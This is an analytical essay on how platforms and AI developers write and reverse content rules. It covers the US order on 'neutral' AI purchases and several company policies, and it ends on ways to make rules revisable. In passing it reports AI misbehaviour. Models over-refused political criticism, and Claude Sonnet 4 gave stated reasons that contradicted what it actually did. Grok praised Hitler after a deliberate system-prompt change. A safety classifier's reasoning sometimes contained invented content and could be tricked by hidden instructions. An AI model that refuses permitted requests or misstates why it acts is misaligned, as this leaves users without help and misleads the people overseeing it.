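The order defines DEI broadly. Almost anyone would object to some items on its list, such as suppressing facts about race or sex, or discriminating on either ground. The list also includes "incorporation of concepts" such as unconscious bias and systemic racism. Psychologists disagree about how much unconscious bias affects behaviour. If a federal analyst asks a model whether unconscious bias influences hiring, the truth-seeking principle requires a fair summary of the research. A model that gives one has arguably incorporated the concept, and the order doesn't explain how describing an idea differs from incorporating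 it.

As evidence of the problem, the order cites a model that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the American founders in pictures, which matches the Gemini episode of 2024. It also cites a model that refused to produce images celebrating the achievements of white people, and one whose output stated that a user should not misgender someone even to stop a nuclear apocalypse.

The historical pictures support the truth-seeking principle well because they were factually wrong. They give weaker support for treating DEI as a dogma, because Google could have corrected them and still varied the people in generic pictures. The order also says the model "was trained" to put DEI before accuracy, which Google has never confirmed. The misgendering example involves a moral judgment rather than historical accuracy, though most people would reject the model's answer.

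Two of the three examples concern images, yet the order's purchasing rule covers only models that generate natural-language responses. The order left the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees how federal agencies carry out the president's policies, to say when agencies should apply the principles to other kinds of AI.

### What the memorandum requires of vendors

OMB issued its instructions on 11 December 2025 as memorandum M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025). Agencies must require compliance with both principles in new contracts for language models. They should also add this requirement to existing contracts where practicable, at the latest before extending them. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing procedures and give staff a way to report answers that violate the principles.

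Every vendor must supply at least four things:

- a policy on acceptable uses of the model
- a card summarising the model, the system or its data, which often covers training, known risks and test scores
- guides for users
- a way for users to report answers that break the principles

Large AI companies already publish much of this for ordinary customers. An agency that wants more assurance can ask for system prompts, the kinds of output that filters block, changes made to satisfy foreign governments, and the results of bias tests. One test Vought mentions uses paired prompts on political subjects. For example, a tester might ask for the best case for more immigration, then the best case for less, and check whether the model argues one side more readily.

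The memorandum advises agencies to avoid demanding model weights where possible. It exempts national security systems but encourages agencies to apply the rules to them where practicable. Agencies don't have to apply the rules to models they obtain under free open-source licences, but they should still check those models. They are to use the memorandum as a guide for image and voice tools where practicable. If a vendor refuses to correct a violation, the agency can end the contract, and under the order the vendor then pays for taking the model out of use.

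In his memorandum, Vought repeats the order's neutrality principle almost word for word but omits "such as DEI" after "ideological dogmas", and he doesn't mention DEI anywhere else. Axios' *White House issues federal agency guidance against "woke" AI* pointed out that the word "woke" occurs only in the order's title, and compared the guidance to how the government would treat high-risk contracts. An official working from the memorandum alone would have no particular doctrine to look for. But the memorandum can't amend the order it carries out, and David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, had said the order was mainly aimed at DEI.

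### How agencies applied the order in 2026

The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges contracts for much of the federal government, tried three versions of a clause on AI and changed how the clause treated neutrality each time.

| Document | Names DEI as a dogma | What it asks on neutrality |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order, July 2025 | Yes | No built-in partisan judgments, unless users prompt them or can readily see them |
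| OMB memorandum, December 2025 | No | The same |
| GSA draft, March 2026 | Yes | "Commercial efforts" to ensure neutrality, with no exception for visible judgments |
| GSA draft, June 2026 | No | Vendors must "ensure" neutrality |
| GSA clause, September 2026 | No | No explicit duty; "reasonable efforts" at accuracy and objectivity |

Unlike the order, the March draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), did not let a company comply by disclosing its judgments. It also barred systems from refusing to answer because of the vendor's "discretionary policies". This would have let federal users override a company's own content rules, including rules unrelated to politics.

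GSA dropped the ban on refusals in June, after criticism from industry. *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) points out that the June version toughened only the neutrality duty. That version removed the reference to DEI, but it also removed the phrase "commercial efforts", so a vendor could no longer excuse a violation by pointing to normal industry practice. It also listed ways a company might introduce ideological content, such as through its choice of training data, fine-tuning and system prompts.

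On 28 September GSA issued a clause that abandoned most of the earlier framework. According to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026), the clause instead imposes a single duty, requiring vendors to make reasonable efforts to have the model prioritise accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity when users want facts or analysis. GSA kept a version of the truth-seeking principle but dropped the explicit duty of neutrality. The clause took effect on 19 October, with formal rulemaking to follow.

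Jessica Tillipman, who studies government purchasing law at George Washington University, welcomed the change in FedScoop's *'Hallelujah': Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*. She said it reflected "how unworkable this requirement is both technically and contractually", though GSA's options were limited while the order stood. The clause no longer lists the "unbiased AI principles", but vendors must still supply documents about them on request. The government also kept the right to test models for "unsolicited ideological content". Depending on how officials read that phrase, it could bring back much of the old duty.

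Three weeks later, the Department of Defense moved in the opposite direction, issuing guidance on 20 October in which it gave contracting staff standard wording to enforce both principles and called compliance with the order and the memorandum "mandatory". MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring 'Unbiased' AI* reports that a contractor has 15 business days to respond to a written notice about a suspect answer, and that officials may adapt the wording to a purchase's risk and complexity. On 13 November, Lyskawa (2026) warned in *DOD's New AI Procurement Guidance Could Stifle Competition* that the broad language could deter smaller companies from bidding and that officials could apply it unevenly.

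GSA had narrowed its own clause, but the executive order remained in force, and the Pentagon was still writing the order's requirements into contracts. The OMB memorandum will expire in December 2027 unless OMB's director extends it, while the order has no end date.

### Misinformation and diversity in NIST's guidance

The administration also wanted to change federal advice on AI that covers more than government purchases. Its AI Action Plan, released alongside the order, recommended removing references to misinformation, DEI and climate change from the AI Risk Management Framework. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) wrote this voluntary guide to help organisations identify and reduce the risks of AI systems.

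It is unclear whether NIST has carried out the recommendation. GSA's September 2026 clause still cites version 1.0 of the framework, which suggests that no new edition had replaced it, though GSA may have kept an outdated reference. Companies could still treat false output as a risk if NIST removed the word "misinformation" from the guide, so the practical effect would depend on what NIST put in its place.

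### Whether the order is neutral

The case for the order rests on the government's role as a buyer. Civil servants use these models to draft documents and answer the public, and citizens of every party pay for them. An agency would have good reason to reject a chatbot that promoted one side. The order says the government should be hesitant to regulate private AI products, and it leaves companies free to sell any model they like to other customers. Crowell & Moring's *In Bid To Ban "Woke AI," White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* (2025) calls the OMB guidance "relatively limited" because it bans no particular model and mainly has agencies request information from vendors.

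The same law firm also considers the guidance the federal government's most significant regulation of AI up to that point. The government is the world's largest buyer of goods and services, so its terms can affect how companies design products for all customers. A company could build a separate version for federal use, but may find it cheaper to adjust the model it sells to everyone. Disclosure is also a lighter burden than the risk of losing a contract over an answer an official considers ideological. GSA reduced that risk in September by capping a vendor's liability for removal costs at 25 per cent of the affected order, according to FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*.

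Critics reply that the order's definition is itself one-sided. Smith (2026), in *The Trump Administration's AI Policy Framework Has an Ideology*, argues that the administration treats efforts to reduce bias as ideological interference and its own assumptions as neutral truth. Smith overstates the point by attributing the phrase "leftist woke agenda" to the order, which doesn't contain it. But the order does call DEI one of the "most pervasive and destructive" ideologies, and it names no doctrine associated with the right.

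Defenders can answer that "such as" makes DEI only an example, and that the rule would apply equally to a model promoting a conservative dogma, which is true on paper. But if a later president changed only the example, to "such as Christian nationalism", many people who find the present text neutral would probably object, even though the general rule would be the same.

The example also affects companies that test their models for unfair treatment of different groups. Baker Botts, a law firm, noted that GSA's March draft gave no standard for distinguishing ideological content from legitimate safety measures. Some state laws increasingly require developers to check whether their models rate job applicants differently by race. Officials could treat such a check as DEI, even though it can detect the racial discrimination that the order condemns.

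By deleting the example, OMB made the rule more even-handed but also vaguer, because a named doctrine at least shows vendors what officials will look for. Corynne McSherry, legal director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, told FedScoop that "ideological content could mean very different things to different people". She worried that officials could use the phrase to reject a company over content they disliked.

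Some researchers doubt that any model can meet the standard. A paper from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, quoted in FedScoop's *OMB lays out requirements for agencies to prevent 'woke AI'* (2025), called true political neutrality in AI "theoretically and practically impossible". An agency could still prefer a model that comes closer to neutrality, and paired prompts could help identify one. But equal treatment of two sides can conflict with accuracy, and the order requires both without specifying which takes priority. For example, if a user asks whether fraud changed the result of the 2020 US presidential election, a model that gives both answers equal weight would be inaccurate.

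The order's choice of examples is the critics' best evidence. It cites the pictures of popes, which Google had withdrawn 17 months earlier, but doesn't mention Grok, which had praised Hitler two weeks before Trump signed the order. That praise followed a deliberate attempt to change the chatbot's politics, and a government worried about ideological tuning in general could hardly have found a more prominent case.

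## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The six cases contain nine rules. Companies reversed eight of them, and the US federal order is still in force.

| Rule | Judgment built in | Kind | Authority relied on | Where it sat | How long it lasted | What triggered the change | Reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google: vary the people in Gemini's pictures | Pictures of people should show a range of race and gender | Moral and prudential | Google's staff | Probably prompt rewriting | 3 weeks | False historical pictures | Repair, by Google's account |
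| Facebook: remove the "man-made" claim | The claim is false and harmful enough to remove | Factual and prudential | Health bodies, fact-checkers | Published policy | 107 days | Open disagreement among experts | Narrowing |
| YouTube: don't contradict official COVID-19 advice | Official advice is reliable enough to enforce | Factual and prudential | WHO, local health authorities | Published policy, detection software | 3 to 5 years, ending in stages | Changing advice, reduced burden of disease | Withdrawal as a separate policy |
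| YouTube: remove claims that fraud decided the 2020 US election | The claims are false and harmful enough to remove | Factual and prudential | Final state results | Published policy | 2.5 years | A new weighing of harm against debate | Withdrawal |
| Twitter: ban targeted misgendering | Misgendering degrades a person | Moral | Twitter's staff | Published policy | About 4.5 years | New owner | Withdrawal, with a weaker version in 2024 |
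| Meta: restrict insults about gender and immigration | Such statements attack people | Moral | Meta's staff | Published policy, confidential guidelines, classifiers | Until January 2025 | US elections, a claimed shift in opinion | Narrowing |
| OpenAI: nothing unsuitable for a professional conversation | Office manners suit a chatbot | Convention | OpenAI's staff | Model Spec | 9 months | Requests from users and developers | Narrowing |
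| xAI: don't avoid politically incorrect claims | Chatbots leave out true claims that offend | Factual | xAI's staff | System prompt | About 10 days | Grok's praise for Hitler | Withdrawal |
| US government: buy only "neutral" models | DEI is a dogma, and neutrality is achievable | Moral and factual | The president | Purchasing rules, contracts | Since July 2025 | None | In force, though GSA softened its own clause |

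### Judgments treated as settled

These rules may have failed because their writers treated a judgment specific to their time as settled. If so, we would expect that a company considered the question closed when it wrote the rule, and reversed the rule after doubts about that judgment spread.

Facebook's ban on the claim that COVID-19 was man-made fits this explanation best. The company called the claim debunked in February 2021 and stopped removing it in May, after respected scientists had publicly called the virus's origin an open question. YouTube's COVID-19 rules fit nearly as well, because YouTube used official advice as the standard and later conceded that such advice can change.

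YouTube's election rule is an exception, because the company still called the fraud claims false when it stopped removing them. It changed only its estimate of what removal achieved and what harm it did. Google also kept its judgment, defending images that show a variety of people even as it withdrew those of female popes. OpenAI never treated its standard of what is suitable for an office as final, because the draft that contained it also said the company was exploring exceptions.

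Twitter's and Meta's rules fit the explanation only if "settled" means settled among the people who wrote them. Many people already rejected Twitter's view of misgendering in 2018, so a collapse in consensus does not explain why the company reversed its rule. xAI dropped its instruction within about ten days, too soon for opinion to have changed. Broadening the explanation to cover these rules makes it hard to refute, because nearly everyone who writes a rule believes in it.

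### Rival explanations

When a rule fails because of poor engineering, its owner is likely to repair it, because the owner still wants what the rule was for. Google's case is the only clear repair in the table, and poor engineering explains it better than anything else. Poor engineering also explains part of the Grok episode, if xAI was right to blame obsolete code. It can't explain why Twitter deleted a sentence from its written policy or why Meta rewrote its policy in January 2025.

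Government pressure explains the start of some rules better than it explains their end. In internal emails, Facebook staff named the Biden administration as one influence on the February 2021 ban. But the same administration was in office when Facebook stopped removing the claim in May, and was still asking the company to do more about vaccine posts. YouTube's record is also evidence against this explanation, because the company adopted its COVID-19 and election rules under Trump and began dropping them under Biden.

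Commercial interest best explains OpenAI's changes, since users' complaints pushed it to loosen its rules and lawsuits pushed it to tighten them. Elsewhere this explanation is often too easy, because almost any company decision can be called good for business. The explanation needs an identifiable cost, such as a lawsuit or a lost contract, and nobody has identified one that Facebook avoided by removing the man-made claim. Google's commercial interest should have stopped it from releasing the faulty pictures at all.

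A change in who held power fits as an explanation best for the reversals at Twitter and Meta. Twitter deleted its policy's sentence on misgendering less than six months after Elon Musk bought the company, and Meta rewrote its policy 13 days before a new president took office. The federal order also followed that change of president. But Mark Zuckerberg ran Facebook both when it banned the claim that COVID-19 was man-made and when it lifted the ban, and Musk owned xAI throughout the Grok episode.

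These explanations mostly account for when a rule fell, and less for why it fell while others survived the same upheaval. When Meta loosened its policy, it kept its software searching for terrorism and child sexual exploitation. When Google brought back Gemini's pictures of people, it still refused to depict minors. So scandals and new governments didn't remove rules at random. This pattern fits a weaker version of the original explanation, in which a disputed judgment makes a rule vulnerable and an accident, a lawsuit or a new owner then brings it down. The evidence is limited, though, because criminal law supports several of the surviving rules and would have protected them even if people had disagreed about them.

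### The moral/conventional distinction

In the 1970s, the developmental psychologist Elliot Turiel devised a test for separating rules that depend on local agreement from rules that don't. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction* describes it, researchers tell a child about someone who breaks a rule, for example by pushing another child off a swing or wearing pyjamas to school. They then ask whether the act would still be wrong if the person in charge allowed it, or if it happened in another place or at another time. By their fourth birthday, most children say that pushing is wrong everywhere, even if the teacher allows it, because it hurts someone, but that wearing pyjamas is acceptable if the school permits it.

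YouTube's rule against contradicting health authorities on masks resembles the rule about pyjamas in two ways. It would reverse if the authorities reversed their advice, and a video that was acceptable in one country could break it in another. But a head teacher can make pyjamas acceptable by permitting them, while the WHO's advice doesn't change whether a mask blocks a virus. YouTube used the authorities as a source of evidence, and Turiel's questions don't distinguish that role from the power to decide. The questions work better on the practical part of the advice, such as whether to save scarce masks for hospitals, because governments could reasonably make different choices about it.

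Twitter's rule on misgendering raises a different difficulty, because the test accurately describes the disagreement but can't settle who is right. Suppose a user keeps calling a transgender woman "he" to degrade her. Supporters of the rule would say that this is wrong in any country, whether or not Twitter allows it, because it hurts her. Musk, the platform's next owner, called declining to use someone's preferred pronouns "at most rude", which makes it closer to a breach of manners, like the pyjamas. X's current clause applies only "where required by local laws", so whether the conduct breaks the rule depends on the law in each place.

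These disputes arise partly because people disagree about what causes harm. In the 1980s Richard Shweder and colleagues found that orthodox Hindus in Bhubaneswar, India, condemned a widow for eating fish and appeared to regard it as a moral wrong. Americans saw nothing wrong with it. Turiel and his colleagues replied that the Indian participants believed fish would arouse the widow's sexual appetite and might lead her to offend her husband's spirit, causing great suffering. On that reading, both groups objected to harm but disagreed about whether the widow's eating fish caused it. In a later study, many American students who condemned abortion or pornography cited the harm they thought it did. People arguing about misgendering may likewise agree that nobody should degrade others but disagree about whether a choice of pronoun does so.

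The psychologist Jonathan Haidt and his colleagues then asked people in Philadelphia and two Brazilian cities about acts meant to be shocking but harmless, such as a family eating its dead dog. Poorer and less educated participants were more likely to treat such acts as moral wrongs, and this difference was much larger than the difference between cities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cautions that Haidt left out Turiel's question about authority and added one about punishment, which Turiel's school rejects as a measure. If the pattern is real, well-paid employees writing rules for a chatbot may treat erotica, for example, as a question of taste when many of their users consider it wrong in itself.

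Other researchers doubt that even harmful acts produce the expected answers. In *Harm, Affect, and the Moral/Conventional Distinction*, Kelly, Stich and colleagues (2007) questioned 1,635 adults online about offences more serious than playground fights. In one pair of stories, a ship's officer whips a drunken sailor, either 300 years ago, when nearly everyone accepted the practice, or in 2004. Another pair compares slavery in ancient Greece and Rome with slavery in the American South. Answers across the stories did not follow the pattern that Turiel's studies had found for playground offences. Critics have challenged the study's methods, and the dispute is unresolved.

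If Kelly and colleagues are right, a person can firmly oppose whipping today and still hesitate to condemn an officer who lived 300 years ago. That hesitation wouldn't show that the modern ban is a mere convention, so a company can't reliably identify its lasting commitments by asking people whether a rule would hold in another century.

Some philosophers think the test is less useful to them than its popularity suggests. *Morality, convention and conventional morality* argues that Turiel claims much less than many philosophers have supposed, and Sackris, in *Dissolving the Moral-Conventional Distinction*, doubts that moral judgment is a distinctive kind of judgment. Even on Turiel's view, the test can only identify which judgments people treat as moral, not whether those judgments are correct. A rule-writer whose answers show that they treat a question as moral can still be wrong about it.

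### Whether the reversals were improvements

In some cases, the original rule may have been right and the reversal a mistake. Meta's decision to allow users to call gay people mentally ill is a plausible example, because it permits insults as well as arguments. YouTube may also have erred in dropping its election rule, if years of false claims have weakened trust in elections. Neither company has published the measurements needed to determine whether its reversal was a mistake.

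Facebook's reversal is easier to defend, although the factual judgment behind its original rule has held up fairly well. Facebook would have been wrong to remove the claim that the virus was man-made without assessing the claim's harm, even if the virus's natural origin had been beyond doubt.

People who judge old rules also do so from a particular time. When Zuckerberg defended Meta's changes in January 2025, he appealed to "mainstream discourse", which is as tied to its period as the opinions behind the old policy. *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe* (Williams, 2015) gives two reasons to expect that present opinion contains serious mistakes.

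His inductive argument starts from past societies, nearly all of which committed grave wrongs that many of their members sincerely approved of. The Romans thought themselves civilised for abolishing human sacrifice, yet they crucified people and kept slaves. The present generation has much the same grounds for confidence as those societies had, so it probably has blind spots too.

The disjunctive argument depends on arithmetic. If a society is 95 per cent sure of each of 15 independent moral positions, the probability that all 15 are right is 0.95^15, or about 46 per cent. The society should therefore expect to be wrong about at least one of them, even though it has good reason to trust each separately.

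The same calculation applies to content rules. Meta's list of forbidden COVID-19 claims had roughly 80 entries in 2023. If the company had been 99 per cent sure of each entry, and the entries had been independent, the chance of a list without a mistake would have been only about 45 per cent. In practice, many entries depended on the same health bodies. That makes a list without mistakes more likely, but it also means that one piece of mistaken advice could have made several entries wrong at once.

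Williams addresses his argument mainly to people who believe in moral truths independent of opinion. Someone who rejects such truths can say that moral views changed between 2018 and 2025, but not that they came closer to being right. Williams also defines a moral catastrophe by large-scale harms closer to death or slavery than to insult, and few content rules come close to causing such harm. His argument about probability still holds for smaller errors, and he includes factual mistakes as well as moral ones, so it covers a list of medical claims as well as a policy on insults.

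Williams's argument doesn't support dropping every disputed rule. He stresses that societies can err in opposite directions, such as by fighting too many foreign wars or too few. A platform can likewise remove too much or too little. He wants a society that finds its mistakes quickly, which might count against removing unpopular claims. But he also wants good ideas to outcompete bad ones, and complains that many people still believe in a debunked link between vaccines and autism. He admits that reforms made for the sake of progress may later need reversing.

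### Choosing values under disagreement

Companies have to write policies before philosophers settle what is right. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020), the philosopher Iason Gabriel argues that designers should look for a fair way to choose principles rather than try to find the true moral theory, because reasonable people hold conflicting beliefs about value. Even someone who had found the truth probably couldn't convince everyone else by evidence and reasoning alone, so building a single moral doctrine into a powerful technology would impose it on people who reject it.

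On this view, a rule can be unfair even if the judgment behind it is correct. Even if Twitter was right that misgendering degrades people, it may still have owed its users a justification that those who disagreed could accept. Gabriel considers three ways of finding principles that meet this standard.

One approach is to look for an overlapping consensus, in which people support the same principle for different reasons. Gabriel thinks human rights are the most promising candidate, because religious and secular traditions in several parts of the world support them. Minorities must also be able to endorse the principle, so this approach differs from following majority opinion, which Zuckerberg came close to doing. But agreement may be shallow. A review of 84 sets of AI ethics guidelines found that they converged on five principles, including fairness and privacy, but differed substantially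 on what those principles meant. Companies and other private bodies had written the largest share of the guidelines, and Africa, Central Asia, and South and Central America were underrepresented.

A second approach is to ask what rules people would choose if they didn't know their own beliefs or position in society. Such a person might turn out to be a transgender woman, or a religious believer who thinks that sex is fixed at birth. They might accept a rule against harassing an individual but reject one against expressing a general opinion. Meta's remaining ban on misgendering private adults who complain is close to that compromise. But the choice is hypothetical, so a company's employees would have to guess the result, and their guesses would probably reflect the assumptions of their time.

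The remaining approach combines people's actual views, by voting or some other method. Voting can fail to produce a consistent answer. For example, suppose three users rank the ways of handling a disputed claim.

| User | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Remove | Label | Leave alone |
| B | Label | Leave alone | Remove |
| C | Leave alone | Remove | Label |

Two of the three prefer removing the claim to labelling it, two prefer labelling it to leaving it alone, and two prefer leaving it alone to removing it. Whichever policy the company picks, a majority prefers another. Gabriel notes that theorists have proved many results of this kind, which show that every method of combining rankings violates some mild condition of reasonableness.

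Gabriel adds that a real consensus must be stable, meaning people still support a principle after seeing it applied. Facebook's ban on the claim that the virus was man-made failed this test even within the company, where an executive came to regret it. But his proposals deal with disagreement about values. A fair procedure can't establish whether a virus came from a laboratory, so a company that bans factual claims still needs evidence.

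### Rules that lasted

All nine rules contained a contested judgment, but this was a condition for including them, so it is not evidence that such judgments cause reversals. The number of reversals also means little without the number of contested rules that companies kept. Eight reversals would be 40 per cent of 20 contested rules but 1 per cent of 800, and nobody has published a count. To test whether contested judgments cause reversals, researchers would need to start with all the rules in force on a certain date, rate how disputed each one was, and see which survived.

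The ban on sexual images of children is the clearest example of a stable rule. It passes both of Turiel's tests, since almost everyone would consider such images wrong in any country, even if an authority permitted them. OpenAI kept this ban while relaxing its restrictions on other sexual material. The ban's scope raises harder questions because OpenAI also applies it to fiction, where no actual child is the victim. A defence of that part has to appeal to indirect harm or to the degradation of children in general. OpenAI's ban on instructions for chemical and biological weapons has also lasted, although it rests on a prudential judgment.

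Some disputed rules have lasted. Meta kept its 2020 ban on Holocaust denial when it loosened other rules in 2025. Historians don't seriously doubt the facts of the Holocaust, but people disagreed about whether a platform should remove posts denying them. YouTube has also kept its ban on claiming that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism. These examples suggest that a rule can survive a dispute over removal if the evidence for its factual judgment is strong, but a rule may also survive because its opponents lack influence.

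### Refusals to criticise rulers

A restriction is especially likely to last if nobody knows it exists. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (July 2026) may have found such a restriction. In March 2026 the Board asked ten models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI for flyers and limericks criticising leaders and institutions in ten places. Five of these places (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) actively punish criticism of those in power. The others (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States) have no laws against such criticism or don't enforce them.

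The models refused 34 per cent of these requests about the restrictive places and 14 per cent of those about the permissive ones. But when the Board asked for yes-or-no opinions about governments, the models refused 41 per cent of the time for both groups.

The models varied widely around this average. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 refused 59 per cent of the critical requests about restrictive places and 16 per cent of the others. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick refused 30 per cent of the first group and none of the second. xAI's Grok 4 Fast refused none in either group, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 refused both at almost the same rate. Some of the study's figures for individual models conflict with its separate table on Taiwan, probably because of a labelling mistake. The figures agree if the table's labels are swapped between the Google and DeepSeek models and between the two OpenAI models. The figures for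 Claude Sonnet 4, Llama and Grok are consistent throughout.

Models' replies also included reasons that didn't match their behaviour. Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five requests for a flyer against Xi Jinping, China's president. The reason given in one reply was that it couldn't criticise any political leader in a protest flyer, yet it wrote all five flyers requested against Donald Trump. The Oversight Board warns that such explanations are unreliable evidence of why a model refused.

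Because it sent its requests from Australia, the Board concludes that models may be spreading one country's speech restrictions to users elsewhere. The flyers support this conclusion less well than the limericks do. The flyer request began by saying that there was a protest in the country concerned, and a model accessed through a programming interface ordinarily receives only the text of the request. It could have treated the user as someone in Bangkok who might go to prison for handing out the flyer. A refusal would then be a precaution for the user's safety, which several models mentioned. This fits the fact that models refused to write flyers more often than limericks, but it doesn't explain why some also refused to write limericks.

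Laws against criticism can't explain why Taiwan, which protects political speech, had the fifth-highest refusal rate of the ten places. The models may have treated Taiwan as a sensitive subject because of its dispute with China, whether through training data or a developer's caution.

A local norm may enter a model unnoticed through its training data. A study published in Nature in May 2026 found that Chinese state-controlled media had entered AI training data and could influence answers about China, according to Fortune (2026). In an example from the Associated Press' *AI Chatbots at Risk of Spreading Government Restrictions on Speech* (2026), ChatGPT was asked in English whether China is a democracy and said that it isn't generally considered one, but when asked in Chinese, it said that this depends on how one defines democracy. The researchers found no evidence that governments had deliberately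 tried to influence chatbots. Their work doesn't directly explain the Oversight Board's results, because the Board asked its questions only in English. The Board says it can't determine the cause of those results.

If the models did absorb these restrictions from their data, no company chose them and there is no policy line to delete. Regulators looking for deliberate bias could miss them. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, asked for comments on a proposed policy against companies that secretly train models to produce "ideologically motivated distortions". Calvert (2026), in *Chilling Political Dissent*, calls the agency's premise speculative but the problem found by the Oversight Board real.

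## Ways to write content rules so that they can be revised

People who write content rules can't know which of their judgments will look wrong in five years. But they can make mistakes easier to find and correct through their choice of where to keep each rule, what to record with it and how to check its effects.

### Keeping the policy outside the model

An ordinary moderation classifier enforces a policy without being given its text. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that the classifier infers the rule from what the examples labelled unsafe have in common, so it keeps applying an old policy until engineers retrain it.

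On 29 October 2025, OpenAI released an alternative, gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of language models of different sizes that anyone can download and modify. A platform gives either model a written policy and a post, and the model writes out its reasoning and then a verdict. To change the rule, the platform edits the policy, and the model applies the new version to the next post.

If Facebook had used such a system in May 2021, it could have deleted the line banning claims that COVID-19 was man-made and stopped the removals that day. A classifier trained on posts removed since February would have kept flagging similar posts. But neither system would have restored the deleted posts or alerted Facebook that the line was a mistake.

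*Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (OpenAI, 2025) compares the two models with Safety Reasoner, the internal tool they are based on, and with some of OpenAI's general models.

| Model | Correct on every policy at once | F1, OpenAI's 2022 moderation data | F1, ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Reasoner | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, larger | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
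| gpt-oss-safeguard, smaller | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| gpt-oss, larger, without the extra training | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |

The scores in the first column understate the model's accuracy on individual policies, because OpenAI gave the model several policies together and counted an answer as correct only if it was right on all of them. OpenAI doesn't say how many policies there were, but with five policies and independent errors, a model that was right 86 per cent of the time on each would score about 47 per cent. F1 combines the share of flagged items that break the policy with the share of violations that the model catches. To use the 2022 data, OpenAI had to adapt one of its policies to allow for later changes, which shows how quickly a set of labels can go out of date.

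Having a model read the written policy makes rules easier to revise, but OpenAI concedes that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still be more accurate, especially on complex risks. Reading a policy for every post is also slow and expensive. In some recent launches, safety reasoning took up to 16 per cent of all the computing power used. In some areas, OpenAI saves time by having small, fast classifiers choose which content its policy-reading model, Safety Reasoner, will examine. Those classifiers learned from labels, so if they miss a post that a new policy forbids, the post never reaches Safety Reasoner.

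The written reasoning isn't fully reliable either, as OpenAI warns that it can include invented content, such as language that doesn't reflect the policy the model was asked to apply. The models are also easier to trick in some ways. When users tried to make the larger one produce a phrase a developer had forbidden, it resisted 79 per cent of the time, compared with 91 per cent for the model it was built from. OpenAI ran that test in a chat setting, which it doesn't recommend for these models, but someone could also hide instructions to the classifier in a post.

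Even a classifier that reads the policy has to interpret it. If the policy bans "degrading" remarks about migrants, what the classifier counts as degrading depends on its training. OpenAI trained Safety Reasoner by rewarding it for matching the judgments of human experts, which also reflect a particular time and place.

Moving the policy out of the classifier also doesn't change what the chatbot itself refuses, because OpenAI trains its main reasoning models directly on its safety policies. For rules trained into a model, *Beyond Static Models* describes training that rewards agreement with current preferences and penalises departures from previously approved behaviour. A heavy penalty would help preserve a ban on bomb-making instructions, but it would also preserve a rule the company had just dropped, unless engineers left that rule out of the penalty.

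### Recording the reasons and setting a review date

Facebook's rule of 8 February 2021 required moderators to remove the claim that COVID-19 was man-made or manufactured. The table shows how the rule could have been written using only what Facebook could have known that day.

| Part | Possible wording | What Facebook would have had to notice |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Someone engineered or manufactured the virus. The rule doesn't cover posts saying that a natural virus escaped from a laboratory. | People were confusing two different claims |
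| Evidence | Fact-checkers rate the claim false, and a 2020 paper in Nature Medicine rejects it. A WHO team in Wuhan has not yet reported. | Investigators were still working on the question, so "debunked" was too strong |
| Harm | Belief in the claim might reduce trust in vaccines. Nobody has assessed this. | It had no estimate of the harm |
| Default action | Label and demote. Remove a post only if it also urges people to do something dangerous. | Unlike the claim that bleach cures the virus, this one didn't tell anyone to do anything |
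| Expiry | 9 May 2021, unless a named executive renews the rule in writing. | Someone would have to defend the rule again in 90 days |

The harm entry would probably have mattered most, because Facebook's staff would have had to face the lack of a harm assessment before the rule took effect rather than five months later.

A milder default, such as labelling a claim instead of removing it, reduces the harm from a mistake. In the first section's model, removing a true claim caused the public a loss of 100 units, so a 20 per cent chance that the claim was true gave an expected loss of 20. If a label discourages only a fifth of the readers that removal would cut off, the expected loss falls to 4. But a label also prevents less harm when the claim is false, so it's a poor choice for claims that could quickly kill someone.

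The expiry date would have made little difference in this case, because Facebook dropped the rule on 26 May anyway, 17 days after the rewritten version would have lapsed. Review dates are more useful for rules nobody is arguing about. YouTube's lawyers gave a different end date for its COVID-19 rules from the one in its policy log, and a fixed expiry date would have prevented this. The US budget office gave its memorandum on "neutral" AI such a date.

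A company can also tie a review to an event, as Meta did with the end of the WHO's COVID-19 emergency. An event can be a better sign than a fixed date that the danger has passed, but an outside body may control when it happens.

Checking each of the roughly 80 claims on Meta's list every 90 days would mean about 325 reviews a year, and busy staff might renew rules without reading the evidence. A candid record also creates legal and political risk. Congressional investigators obtained Facebook's internal emails about the 2021 rule, and employees who expect that to happen again may hesitate to write "nobody has assessed this". The case for review dates rests on examples, since none of the companies has published a comparison of rules with and without review dates.

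### Relying on principles and judgment

Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic rewrites Claude's guiding principles*, reports that Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, is moving away from training it to follow a simple list of principles. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) instead explains the values the company wants Claude to have and the reasons for them, and generally favours "cultivating good values and judgment over strict rules and decision procedures". Anthropic wants Claude to understand most situations well enough to work out any rule the company might have written, and to act well where such a rule would fail.

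A video on masks could break YouTube's COVID-19 rule by siding with either the WHO or the CDC. A model that understood the rule's purpose could have explained the disagreement and the evidence on each side.

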